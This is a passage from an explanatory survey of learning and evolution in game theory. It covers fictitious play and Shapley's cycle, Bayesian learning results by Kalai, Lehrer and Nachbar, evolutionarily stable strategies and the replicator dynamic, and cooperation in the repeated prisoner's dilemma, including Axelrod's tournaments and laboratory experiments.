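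Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traced problems of this kind to a change in the procedure. Brown had the players update in turn, so that one takes the other's latest move into account before choosing, but later theorists had them update at the same time. If Sheila counts Bruce's trip to B before setting out, she goes to B as well and they meet on the first day. Berger proved that updating in turn always leads to a pure equilibrium in potential games without tied payoffs, because every switch raises the potential, so the players cannot cycle. This result is more useful for computing an equilibrium than for two people who have to choose at the same moment.

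### Shapley's cycle

In 1964, Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave an example in which even the frequencies never settle. Each player has three strategies. In restaurant terms, Bruce wants to eat where Sheila eats, and Sheila wants to be one restaurant further on than Bruce, in the order A, B, C and back to A. Whoever succeeds gets 1, and anybody who fails gets 0:

| Bruce's choice | Sheila goes to A | Sheila goes to B | Sheila goes to C |
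|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bruce 1, Sheila 0 | Bruce 0, Sheila 1 | both 0 |
| B | both 0 | Bruce 1, Sheila 0 | Bruce 0, Sheila 1 |
| C | Bruce 0, Sheila 1 | both 0 | Bruce 1, Sheila 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both choose each restaurant a third of the time, and each earns a third on average. If both go to A in the first round and then follow fictitious play, staying where they are when two restaurants tie, Sheila forecasts A and moves to B. Bruce stays at A for two more rounds, until his record of Sheila favours B, and then joins her. They spend four rounds there together, until her record of him favours B and she moves to C. Bruce follows, and the chase continues round the three restaurants.

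Play also cycles in the coin-matching game, but there the frequencies even out. In this game the successive outcomes last for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds, and each later run is nearly 50 percent longer than the one before. The runs lengthen because new play must outweigh an ever larger record before either player will switch. After 118 rounds, Bruce has gone to A 64 percent of the time. After 282 rounds, he has gone to A only 27 percent of the time and to B 62 percent, and the frequencies never settle.

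One player succeeds in every round, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with two thirds in equilibrium. But each keeps forecasting from the other's overall frequencies, even though the other repeats the same strategy for dozens of rounds at a time. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, finds it disturbing that the players fail to notice cycles that are obvious to an outsider. Shapley's game is not an isolated case. Krishna and Sjöström (1998), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that outside zero-sum games, fictitious play generally cannot converge in cycles to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two strategies. Fictitious play can also fail to converge in coordination games with more than two strategies, as Foster and Young showed with an example in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination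 Games*.

### Players who can learn any pattern they thought possible

Fictitious players miss the pattern because they assume the opponent draws moves with the same fixed frequencies in every round. A Bayesian starts with probabilities for various hypotheses and revises them according to how well each predicted what happened. Nachbar notes that an impatient Bayesian who was certain that the frequencies were fixed, and unsure only what they were, would play exactly as a fictitious player does.

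Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave Bayesian players much more freedom. The same players play an infinitely repeated game. Each begins with a subjective belief about the others' strategies for the whole game, including strategies that respond to earlier moves, and chooses a strategy that maximises her own expected payoff over time. She knows her own payoff function and her discount rate, which sets how much less a payoff counts if it comes a round later. She need not know the others' payoffs or whether they are rational. As in fictitious play, she learns only about other people, and her preferences are fixed before the game starts.

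Suppose Sheila thinks it 10 percent likely that Bruce always works hard, and 90 percent likely that he tosses a coin every week to decide. A coin would produce five hard weeks in a row with probability 1/32. If she sees this happen, her probability that he always works hard rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/32), or 78 percent, and further hard weeks push it towards certainty. But if that probability had started at zero, no evidence could have raised it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability.

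Kalai and Lehrer rule out this kind of blindness by requiring every player's belief to give some probability to whatever can happen under the strategies the players really use. One way to meet this condition is for each player to give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others have chosen. The players' forecasts of the rest of the game then become accurate, and since each is playing a best reply to those forecasts, they end up playing very nearly as in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They may still be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer also show that in Harsanyi's games, players who are unsure of one another's payoffs, and who start in an equilibrium of that uncertain game, eventually play as if they knew those payoffs.

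Nachbar showed that the condition is harder to meet than it looks, and that being open-minded is not enough. No forecasting method can succeed against every opponent, because an opponent could always do whatever the method forecasts as less likely. A player can therefore hope to learn only a limited set of strategies, such as those simple enough for a short computer program. But a player who can learn every strategy in such a set usually has a best reply that lies outside it.

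Nachbar's example is a repeated coin-matching game between Sheila, who wants the coins to match, and Bruce, who wants them to differ. Each thinks that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss the coin every time, and gives each of these some probability. None of the three is a best reply to such a belief, because a player who expects to find out what the opponent is doing should plan to exploit it. An obvious best reply is to show either face in the first round, and from then on to show whatever beats the opponent's first choice. If both begin with heads, Sheila stays with heads and Bruce switches to tails for good. Bruce sees only heads and rightly concludes that Sheila always shows heads. Sheila has seen both faces, so she concludes that Bruce tosses his coin and that heads is as good a choice as tails. She loses every round after the first and attributes this to bad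 luck. In equilibrium, both would play randomly and each would win half the time.

If both players had tossed their coins throughout, Kalai and Lehrer's condition would have held and play would have matched the equilibrium. But tossing is a best reply only for a player who gives no probability to "always heads" or "always tails", so the players' beliefs would have to be in equilibrium before they started. The problem also arises in games without conflict. If both players want their coins to match but the coins differ in the first round, the same reasoning leads both to switch, and they can go on mismatching for ever.

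Enlarging the set of strategies doesn't help. Nachbar's theorem covers any set that treats the players alike, is not tailored to their payoffs, and includes the trivial variants of each strategy in it, such as the one that swaps heads for tails. For any definite strategy that Sheila adopts, such a set contains one for Bruce that beats it in every round. If she could learn to recognise Bruce's strategy, she would do better to plan for it, so her own strategy is not a best reply. In the coin-matching game this holds however patient the players are. In other games without a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative), the proof requires the players to be impatient enough. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extended the result to a larger class of games and beliefs.

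Nachbar argues only that caution and rationality cannot guarantee that learning succeeds, not that it must fail or is even likely to. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is correct, but it does not explain how players come to have beliefs that suit one another so well. Nachbar concludes that "some degree of naiveté is unavoidable" in players who learn, which makes the fictitious player's simple view of her opponent look less like a peculiar defect.

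## 1973 to 1982: strategies that spread in animal populations

Even a naive learner such as the fictitious player knows her payoff function and calculates a best reply to what she expects others to do. Biologists who applied game theory to animals in the 1970s dropped both assumptions. In their models, an animal inherits its strategy, and the payoff is a contest's effect on its reproductive success. The animal does not need to have preferences.

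### Why animals hold back in fights

In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks do not attack an opponent who turns away and exposes its side. This restraint is puzzling because males often fight for mates or territory and winners pass on more of their genes, so selection might be expected to favour fighting to the death. Biologists usually explained the restraint by its benefit to the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) found this explanation inadequate, because selection between whole groups is likely to be effective only in special circumstances. They asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

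They simulated contests in which an animal could fight conventionally, retreat, or use a dangerous tactic that had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent each time. Winning added 60 to an animal's payoff and a serious injury subtracted 100, with smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. "Hawk" always used the dangerous tactic. "Mouse" never did, and fled from any opponent who did. "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless attacked dangerously, and then hit back. "Bully" attacked but backed down from opponents who hit back, and "Prober-Retaliator" was a Retaliator that occasionally tried a dangerous attack to see whether the opponent would hit back.

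Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each pairing to find which strategies would do best in a population made up almost entirely of one type. Among Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so Mice would leave more offspring. Among Mice, a Hawk averaged 80 and a Mouse 29. Among Retaliators, a Hawk averaged −18.1 and a Retaliator 29, and no other strategy beat 29. Selection on individuals could therefore produce limited fighting. But Hawk becomes stable if each dangerous move injures with probability 0.9, or if retreating carries as large a penalty as a serious injury, as it might in a species whose males get only one chance to win a mate.

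*Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) describes how far biologists had moved from classical game theory by this point. R. A. Fisher and Richard Lewontin had applied it to evolution earlier, but they treated a whole species or population as the player and kept the classical solution for zero-sum games. Maynard Smith took over little more than the payoff table. In 1972 he wrote of a "logical similarity" between the role of human reason in conflicts between people and the role of natural selection in fights between animals. Grüne-Yanoff found no evidence that Maynard Smith or Price had read Nash.

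### Hawks and Doves

Textbooks usually explain the idea with a smaller game, Hawk-Dove. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk attacks until it gets hurt or its opponent gives way, and a Dove retreats from any attack. Two Doves share the prize. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that costs 6, so each averages (2 − 6)/2 = −2. One animal's payoffs are:

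| Own strategy | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If animals meet at random and a share *h* of them are Hawks, a Hawk averages 2 − 4*h* and a Dove 1 − *h*. Hawks do better than Doves when they make up less than a third of the population and worse when they make up more. At one third, both average 2/3. In a population of only Doves, each would get 1, but a single Hawk would get 2 and leave more offspring.

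The arithmetic is the same whether a third of the animals always fight or every animal fights in a third of its contests. The game also has Nash equilibria in which one player is a Hawk and the other a Dove. But if nothing distinguishes the contestants, they cannot settle which should give way.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of a population has adopted it, no mutant strategy would bring higher reproductive success. Formally, a strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of these holds:

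- S earns more against S than M does.
- S and M earn the same against S, but S earns more against M than M earns against itself.

When mutants are rare, almost every opponent uses S, so whether the mutants spread usually depends on the payoffs against S. If those are equal, it depends on the payoffs in the few contests against mutants.

In Hawk-Dove, let S be the strategy of fighting with probability one third. Hawks and Doves both earn 2/3 against S, so any mixture of the two earns the same. A mutant that fights with probability *m* earns 1 − 3*m*² against its own kind, and S earns 4/3 − 2*m* against the mutant. S therefore earns 3(*m* − 1/3)² more, which is positive unless *m* is 1/3. A mutant that always fights (*m* = 1) averages −2 against others like it, while S averages −2/3 against them. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that a mixed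 strategy of this kind is the likely result wherever nothing distinguishes the contestants.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a best reply to itself, so a population that uses it is in a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. In the stag hunt, working hard with probability 0.6 is an equilibrium in which everybody averages 3. But mutants who always work hard get 5 from one another, while the mixed strategy gets 4.2 against them, so the mutants spread. Always working hard and always slacking are both evolutionarily stable, although a population of slackers gets less. Rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy. In its only equilibrium, everyone plays each move a third of the time, and a mutant who always plays rock does as well as this mixture, both against the mixture and against other rock players.

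Even Retaliator fails this test, although Maynard Smith and Price called it evolutionarily stable. Retaliators and Mice both average 29 against either type, because they never fight dangerously with each other. Mice could therefore become more common by chance. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that if Mice exceeded 7 percent of the population, Prober-Retaliators would replace Retaliators as the main type.

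They also considered contests without injury, which the animal willing to hold out longer wins. The prize adds *v* to the winner's fitness, and waiting reduces the fitness of both animals. No fixed limit on waiting is stable, because a mutant prepared to wait slightly longer would win every time. The stable strategy is to choose a limit at random, with probability density (1/*v*)e^(−*x*/*v*) for a limit that reduces fitness by *x*. When two such animals meet, each wins half the time and loses *v*/2 on average by waiting, so their combined losses equal the value of the prize on average.

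### The replicator dynamic

The definition of evolutionary stability compares payoffs but does not describe how a population changes. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied an equation for this. Suppose *n* animals in a population of *N* use some strategy, and their number grows at a rate *r*. The whole population grows at the average rate *R*, with each strategy counted in proportion to its share. The strategy's share is *s* = *n*/*N*. Since the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of its top minus that of its bottom,

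d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*r* − *R*).

Taylor and Jonker then used the strategy's payoff as its growth rate, so a share grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. Biologists later named this the replicator dynamic. If every animal also has the same number of offspring regardless of contests, those offspring raise *r* and *R* equally and cancel out.

When there are only two strategies, and a share *x* of the population uses the first, its payoff exceeds the average by (1 − *x*) times the difference between the two payoffs. In the stag hunt, high effort earns 5*x* and low effort 3, so

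d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 3).

If 70 percent start with high effort, the share rises at a rate of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 and approaches 100 percent. If 50 percent start with high effort, the share changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.125 and falls toward zero. The threshold is 0.6, as Sheila calculated from her payoffs, although nobody calculates it here. In Hawk-Dove, the share of Hawks changes at the rate *h*(1 − *h*)(1 − 3*h*), so it approaches one third from any starting mixture.

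A rest point is a state in which the shares stop changing. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list four links between rest points and Nash equilibria:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- A strict Nash equilibrium, in which any other strategy would earn less, attracts every population that starts close enough to it. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt do this.
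- If every strategy is present at the start and the population settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium.
- If small disturbances to a rest point stay small, it is a Nash equilibrium.

None of these statements holds in reverse. A population in which everybody works hard in the prisoner's dilemma is at rest, because there are no slackers to multiply, but it is not in equilibrium. A population also need not settle down. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three moves cycle forever. If a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, the shares spiral outwards until nearly everyone is using the same move at any given time.

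In *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) proved that evolutionary stability does guarantee that nearby populations return. They found a quantity that always rises as the population approaches the stable state. In Hawk-Dove it is *h*^(1/3) × (1 − *h*)^(2/3), which is largest when a third of the population are Hawks. Its growth rate is 3(*h* − 1/3)², the same expression that measured the stable strategy's advantage over mutants. The guarantee depends on continuous change. Taylor and Jonker showed that if one generation replaces another all at once, a population can overshoot and move away from an evolutionarily stable state.

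They also found a rest point that attracts nearby populations but is not evolutionarily stable. In a game with three strategies, the population rests when the strategies are in the ratio 15:11:9. A small group of invaders using only the first two strategies, in the ratio 18:17, does slightly better on average than the residents. But most of that success goes to invaders using the second strategy, so the invaders' ratio changes at once, and the population circles back to where it began. To keep their advantage, the invaders would have to share their reproductive success among themselves.

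### Akin's theorem

Rational players reject strictly dominated strategies. Animals that inherit their strategies cannot do this, but selection can have the same effect, as *Domination or Equilibrium* (Akin, 1980) helped to show. Under the replicator dynamic, strictly dominated strategies disappear in the long run if every strategy, however rare, is present at the start.

The prisoner's dilemma version of the stag hunt, where a slacker gets 6 beside a hard worker, shows why. If a share *x* works hard, slackers average 3 + 3*x* and hard workers 5*x*. The gap, 3 − 2*x*, is always at least 1, so the ratio of slackers to hard workers grows at least as fast as e^*t*. If there is one slacker for every 99 hard workers at the start, fewer than one animal in 200 will be working hard after ten units of time. If there are no slackers at the start, all go on working hard, since the equation cannot introduce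 a strategy that none of them uses.

The theorem does not cover weakly dominated strategies, which sometimes do worse than an alternative and never do better. It also depends on the equation used to model how strategies spread. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found reasonable copying rules under which even strictly dominated strategies survive.

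### What replaced offspring when the players were people

Taylor and Jonker noted that the same kind of process could arise if individuals switched to whichever strategies were doing well. Economists and other social scientists took up the theory in the 1980s. Grüne-Yanoff explains that many of them wanted to keep Nash equilibrium without its implausible assumptions about what players know. Binmore pointed out that rationality could not be so crucial if game theory predicted the behaviour of insects, which "can hardly be said to think at all."

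An animal's payoff affects the population whether or not anybody notices it, but a person's payoff affects what people do later only if she, or somebody who might copy her, notices and values it. Applying the theory to people therefore meant replacing inheritance with learning, which brought preferences back into the theory. Karl Schlag and others later derived the replicator dynamic from rules by which people copy one another.

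Social scientists also needed a substitute for reproductive success. The replicator equation subtracts the average payoff from each strategy's payoff, so it needs payoffs that can be compared between individuals. Biologists can in principle make such comparisons by counting offspring, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs do not allow them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), many cultural models measure payoffs in something that people always want more of and that can be compared between them, such as money or land. This severely limits the problems those models can address.

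The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled two people dividing a cake of ten slices. Each demands some number of slices and gets them if the two demands add up to ten or less, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms ran the replicator dynamic from random starting points, and about 62 percent of the time the whole population ended up demanding five slices. Other populations became stuck with two thirds demanding four and one third demanding six, because everyone then averages four slices and someone who demanded five would average only 3.3. Equal division became almost certain once people were somewhat more likely to meet others who made the same demand. The model shows how a habit of equal sharing could have spread, but showing that it did spread this way would take historical evidence.

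The economist Robert Sugden adapted the theory to people more carefully than most. In a 1986 book, he distinguished utility from reproductive success, and learning by experience from natural selection. Sugden's players compare their own options as they gain experience, so his theory doesn't require comparing one person's payoff with another's. Grüne-Yanoff finds that other economists often wrote of "social" or "cultural" selection without saying what people copied or how, and seldom checked these accounts against evidence. Biologists, by contrast, had tested their models on particular species. Skyrms considers the replicator dynamic a natural starting point for studying cultural evolution but not a complete account of it, and puts more trust in results that still hold when the equation changes.

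### Can it explain a single encounter?

In 2000 the economist Herbert Gintis objected that evolutionary game theory cannot replace classical theory. Classical theory explains isolated encounters between the same players throughout, each trying to maximise their payoff, while evolutionary theory explains regularities in whole populations, where individuals come and go and strategies persist because others copy them. If two firms are negotiating a merger unlike any before it, there is no population of such mergers, and so there are no population shares for the replicator dynamic to track. Gintis did not think classical theory had succeeded with such cases either, and looked to principles that nobody had yet developed.

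One reply is that few human encounters are isolated from earlier experience. Bruce and Sheila may never have worked together, but both have had other colleagues and learned something about how much to rely on them. The winners in Nagel's first round had presumably learned elsewhere how far other people tend to reason. What looks like a one-shot game may therefore be another round of a recurrent game that people have played all their lives.

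This reply to Gintis is stronger the more closely earlier situations resemble the present one. The replicator dynamic takes a single game as given, so it cannot be used to predict which past experiences people will apply to a new game. A worker used to stag hunts may treat a prisoner's dilemma as another stag hunt and work hard beside an opportunist. The reply is convincing for lunches and shared work, where people have plenty of similar experience, but weak for an unprecedented merger.

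## From 1980: repeated play with the same partner

The animals in these models face a new opponent in every contest, but Bruce and Sheila see each other every week. Game theorists have mostly studied repeated games like theirs using the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When the game is played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

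### When the players know which round is the last

Suppose Bruce and Sheila know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, no later rounds remain, so both defect whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in the ninth round can therefore affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same argument, known as backward induction, applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Each player gets 10 in total, but would have got 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

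The argument gets weaker the further back it goes. Sheila needs to know only her own payoffs to decide in the last round, but in the first she has to be sure that Bruce expects her to expect him to defect, and so on through all the later rounds. If she thinks he might return cooperation for a while, whatever his reason, she may do better by cooperating at first.

### When another round is always possible

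Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* of playing another. Bruce uses a strategy called "grim". He cooperates until Sheila defects, and then defects until the game ends. If she defects, she gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least 1 if *w* is at least 1/2. Two players who both use grim are then in equilibrium.

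"Tit for tat" is more lenient. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Sheila could defect once against it and then go back to cooperating. She would gain 2 in the first round and lose 3 in the next, when she cooperates while Bruce retaliates. She comes out ahead if 2 is more than 3*w*, so tit for tat is a best reply to itself only if *w* is at least 2/3.

Cooperation is then possible, but so are many other outcomes. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, however long the game lasts. They could also take turns defecting, for an average of 2.5 each, or Sheila could cooperate every time and let Bruce defect in every fourth round, which gives her 2.25 and him 3.5. Each can enforce such an arrangement by threatening to defect for good if the other departs from it. The folk theorem says that if players are patient enough, a subgame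 perfect equilibrium can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than she could guarantee herself, which here is 1. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance "an embarrassment of riches".

The choice becomes easier to see if the players consider only two plans. With a 3/4 chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, and the expected totals for one player are:

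| Own plan | Partner uses tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a coordination problem in which Sheila cannot tell from the payoffs what Bruce will do. Tit for tat is the better choice if the probability that the partner also uses it is above 1/5. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to use either one. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium if *w* is at least 0.5, but it is risk dominant only if *w* is at least 0.6, because a player who doubts her partner must also allow for the 0 she gets if he defects first.

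### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game, and had every program play every other, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 moves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Backward induction would have led every program to defect throughout and score 200 points per match. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won with an average of 504 points per match, according to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*. Two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 each.

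Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, which 62 people or teams entered without knowing how long matches would last. Axelrod drew the lengths in advance, using a 0.346 percent chance of ending after each move, and each pair played five matches averaging 151 moves. Tit for tat won again by doing fairly well against almost every opponent. It defects only in answer to a defection, so it never finishes a match with more points than its opponent.

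Axelrod also simulated successive generations, in which each program's share of the population grew in proportion to its score against the current mixture. This process is close to the replicator dynamic but runs in discrete steps. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, reports that tit for tat eventually displaced all its rivals.

This can happen in a population where a third of the players always cooperate, a third always defect and a third use tit for tat, with a 3/4 chance of another round after each one. In the first generation defectors average 10.7, tit for tat 9 and unconditional cooperators 8. The defectors' share rises to about 63 percent by the tenth generation, but by then few unconditional cooperators remain for them to exploit. Tit for tat players still earn 12 from one another, so they do better than the defectors and take over.

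Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code of the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate version of tit for tat, which had come third in the original tournament, won 31 percent, so with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced another winner. The entries cooperated 75 percent of the time on average. Knight and colleagues attribute this partly to entrants who knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and designed programs to cooperate with it.

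Tit for tat's success depends on facing opponents like these. When Knight and colleagues added as many as four strategies from a modern library to the original entries, it was still the most likely winner. But in a field of 272 strategies, in which the original entries were a minority, strategies that researchers had trained by computer took most of the top places. Among the original entries, Borufsen's strategy ranked highest, at 16th.

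### Why tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable

In a population that uses tit for tat, everybody cooperates, and a defector does worse if *w* is above 2/3. But a mutant that always cooperates does just as well as everyone else, so it can become more common by chance. This alone means tit for tat fails Maynard Smith and Price's definition.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that selection can actively favour such a mutant. Their argument, as Brembs sets it out, involves two mutants:

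- "Tit for two tats" retaliates only after two defections in a row. Among tit for tat players it always cooperates, so nobody can tell the two apart.
- "Suspicious tit for tat" defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Recurrent mutation keeps a few of these players in the population.

When tit for tat meets the suspicious player, it defects in response to the opening defection just as the other player switches to cooperation. The two keep alternating, so tit for tat receives 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and receives 0, 3, 3, 3 and so on. With a 3/4 chance of another round, the expected total is 8.6 for tit for tat and 9 for tit for two tats. Tit for two tats does as well as tit for tat against everybody else, so it spreads. It is also easier to exploit, because a player who defects in every other round averages 4 per round against it.

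The same reasoning works against any pure strategy if *w* is large enough (above 1/3 with these payoffs). Every strategy has mutants that differ from it only in situations that never come up among its own players. A third type can create such a situation, and the mutant may do better in it. For constant defection, one such mutant is suspicious tit for tat, which always defects among defectors but returns cooperation when another player offers it.

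Boyd later solved this problem in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every situation comes up sooner or later, so any difference in a mutant's strategy eventually shows in its play. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Constant defection meets this condition, so mistakes can make defection stable as well as cooperation.

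### What one mistake does

Tit for tat does not satisfy Boyd's condition. If Bruce and Sheila both use it and Bruce defects by accident in the second round, she retaliates in the third, when he is cooperating again, and he retaliates in the fourth. They take turns defecting until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead both to defect at the same time. If each player is as likely to cooperate by mistake as to defect by mistake, each of the four possible outcomes will occur in a quarter of the rounds in the long run. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round, however rare the mistakes are.

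Knight and colleagues found the same weakness in the second tournament. When they reversed 1 percent of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which has ways of ending a cycle of retaliation, came tenth. They add that this test is not quite fair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

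One remedy is "generous tit for tat", which sometimes cooperates after a defection. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund calculated that, with these payoffs, the best rate of forgiveness is one third. In a simulation they published in 1992, they started with 100 strategies, each with one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. Defectors multiplied first. It took a strategy close to tit for tat to displace them, and the generous version then displaced that strategy.

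Nowak and Sigmund then let strategies depend on the player's own last move as well. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) describes a rule they also called "Pavlov". A player who received 5 or 3 repeats her last move, and a player who received 1 or 0 changes it. The table shows what happens after Bruce's mistake in round 2, with C for cooperation, D for defection and Bruce's move first:

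| Round | Both use tit for tat | Both use win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (Bruce's mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

With win-stay, lose-shift, Bruce receives 5 in round 2 and defects again, while Sheila receives 0 and switches to defection. In round 3 both receive 1, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4.

Players using the rule also exploit unconditional cooperators. A player who defects against one by accident gets 5 and goes on defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot spread by chance and let defectors invade, as they can among tit for tat players. Nowak and Sigmund ran 40 simulations, introducing a random mutant about once every hundred generations. Brembs reports that a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift came to dominate in more than 80 percent of the runs.

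Win-stay, lose-shift has a weakness too. It returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, so a player who always defects against it gets 5 and 1 in turn. This averages 3, the same as the payoff for mutual cooperation. According to Brembs, a version that returns to cooperation slightly less reliably after mutual defection can resist constant defectors. If the payoff for defecting alone were 4 instead of 5, a constant defector would average only 2.5, and the problem would disappear.

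The two strategies also differ in what a player must know. To use tit for tat, Sheila has to see Bruce's moves, but she can ignore her own payoffs. To use win-stay, lose-shift, she only has to remember what she did and recognise whether she was satisfied with the result. She does not need to know the payoff function, or even that she has a partner.

All of these strategies rely on partners staying together. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied defectors who leave as soon as a partner retaliates. In their example, which Brembs reproduces, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2. If finding a new partner takes three rounds, a defector gets 2 every four rounds, or 0.5 per round. Cooperators do better only if their partnerships last more than three rounds on average, because they too must search when a partnership ends. If a search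 takes only one round, the defector gets 1 per round and cooperation cannot survive.

### What people do in the laboratory

In the 1970s and 1980s, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan tested the theory by having people play a prisoner's dilemma that ended at random. In their 1978 experiment, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 percent. But each person played only one repeated game per condition, against a programmed opponent, so people had little chance to learn.

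Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people more time. They had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Mutual defection paid 25 points, and if one player defected alone, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4. The table shows how likely a player must think it that her partner will use a cooperative strategy before it pays her to do the same, and how often people cooperated in the first round of a game:

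| Chance of another round | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Confidence needed | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Everybody knew the money payoffs and the chance of another round from the beginning, but these made little difference in the first game. As people gained experience, cooperation fell from 29 percent in the first ten rounds of the session to under 6 percent after 110 rounds where it could not be an equilibrium. Over the same period, it fell from 31 to 22 percent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47 to 71 percent where it was risk dominant. Even so, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of the nine risk-dominant sessions.

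Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that a student whose last partner had opened with cooperation was more likely to open the next game that way, by between 7 and 34 percentage points depending on the condition. Long games also tended to make students more cooperative in the next one, even though the chance of another round never changed. The students behaved rather like fictitious players, forecasting from past partners' behaviour and choosing a reply, but they chose between plans for a whole repeated game rather than between single moves.

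In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 experiments of this kind, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. For Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, they estimate that increasing the chance of another round from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent in their fifteenth. So with experience, people cooperate more when another round is likely and less when it is unlikely. By the fifteenth game, people cooperated in the first round 63 percent of the time where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 percent where it was not.

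Cooperation also depends on whether players know which round is last. In the 2005 experiment *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games with a random end than in games of the same expected length with a fixed end. According to the survey, cooperation typically collapses near the end of fixed-length games. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round of these games, but people often cooperate in the earlier rounds.

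The survey also covers attempts to identify the strategies people use. Always defecting, grim and tit for tat together account for most behaviour in 15 of 17 conditions. Unconditional cooperation is rare, and win-stay, lose-shift is never common, despite its success in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Those simulations ran for up to ten million generations, while the students played for less than an hour. The students may also have brought habits from outside the laboratory, where people are used to retaliating but not to answering mutual defection with sudden cooperation.

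### When the learning rule itself evolves

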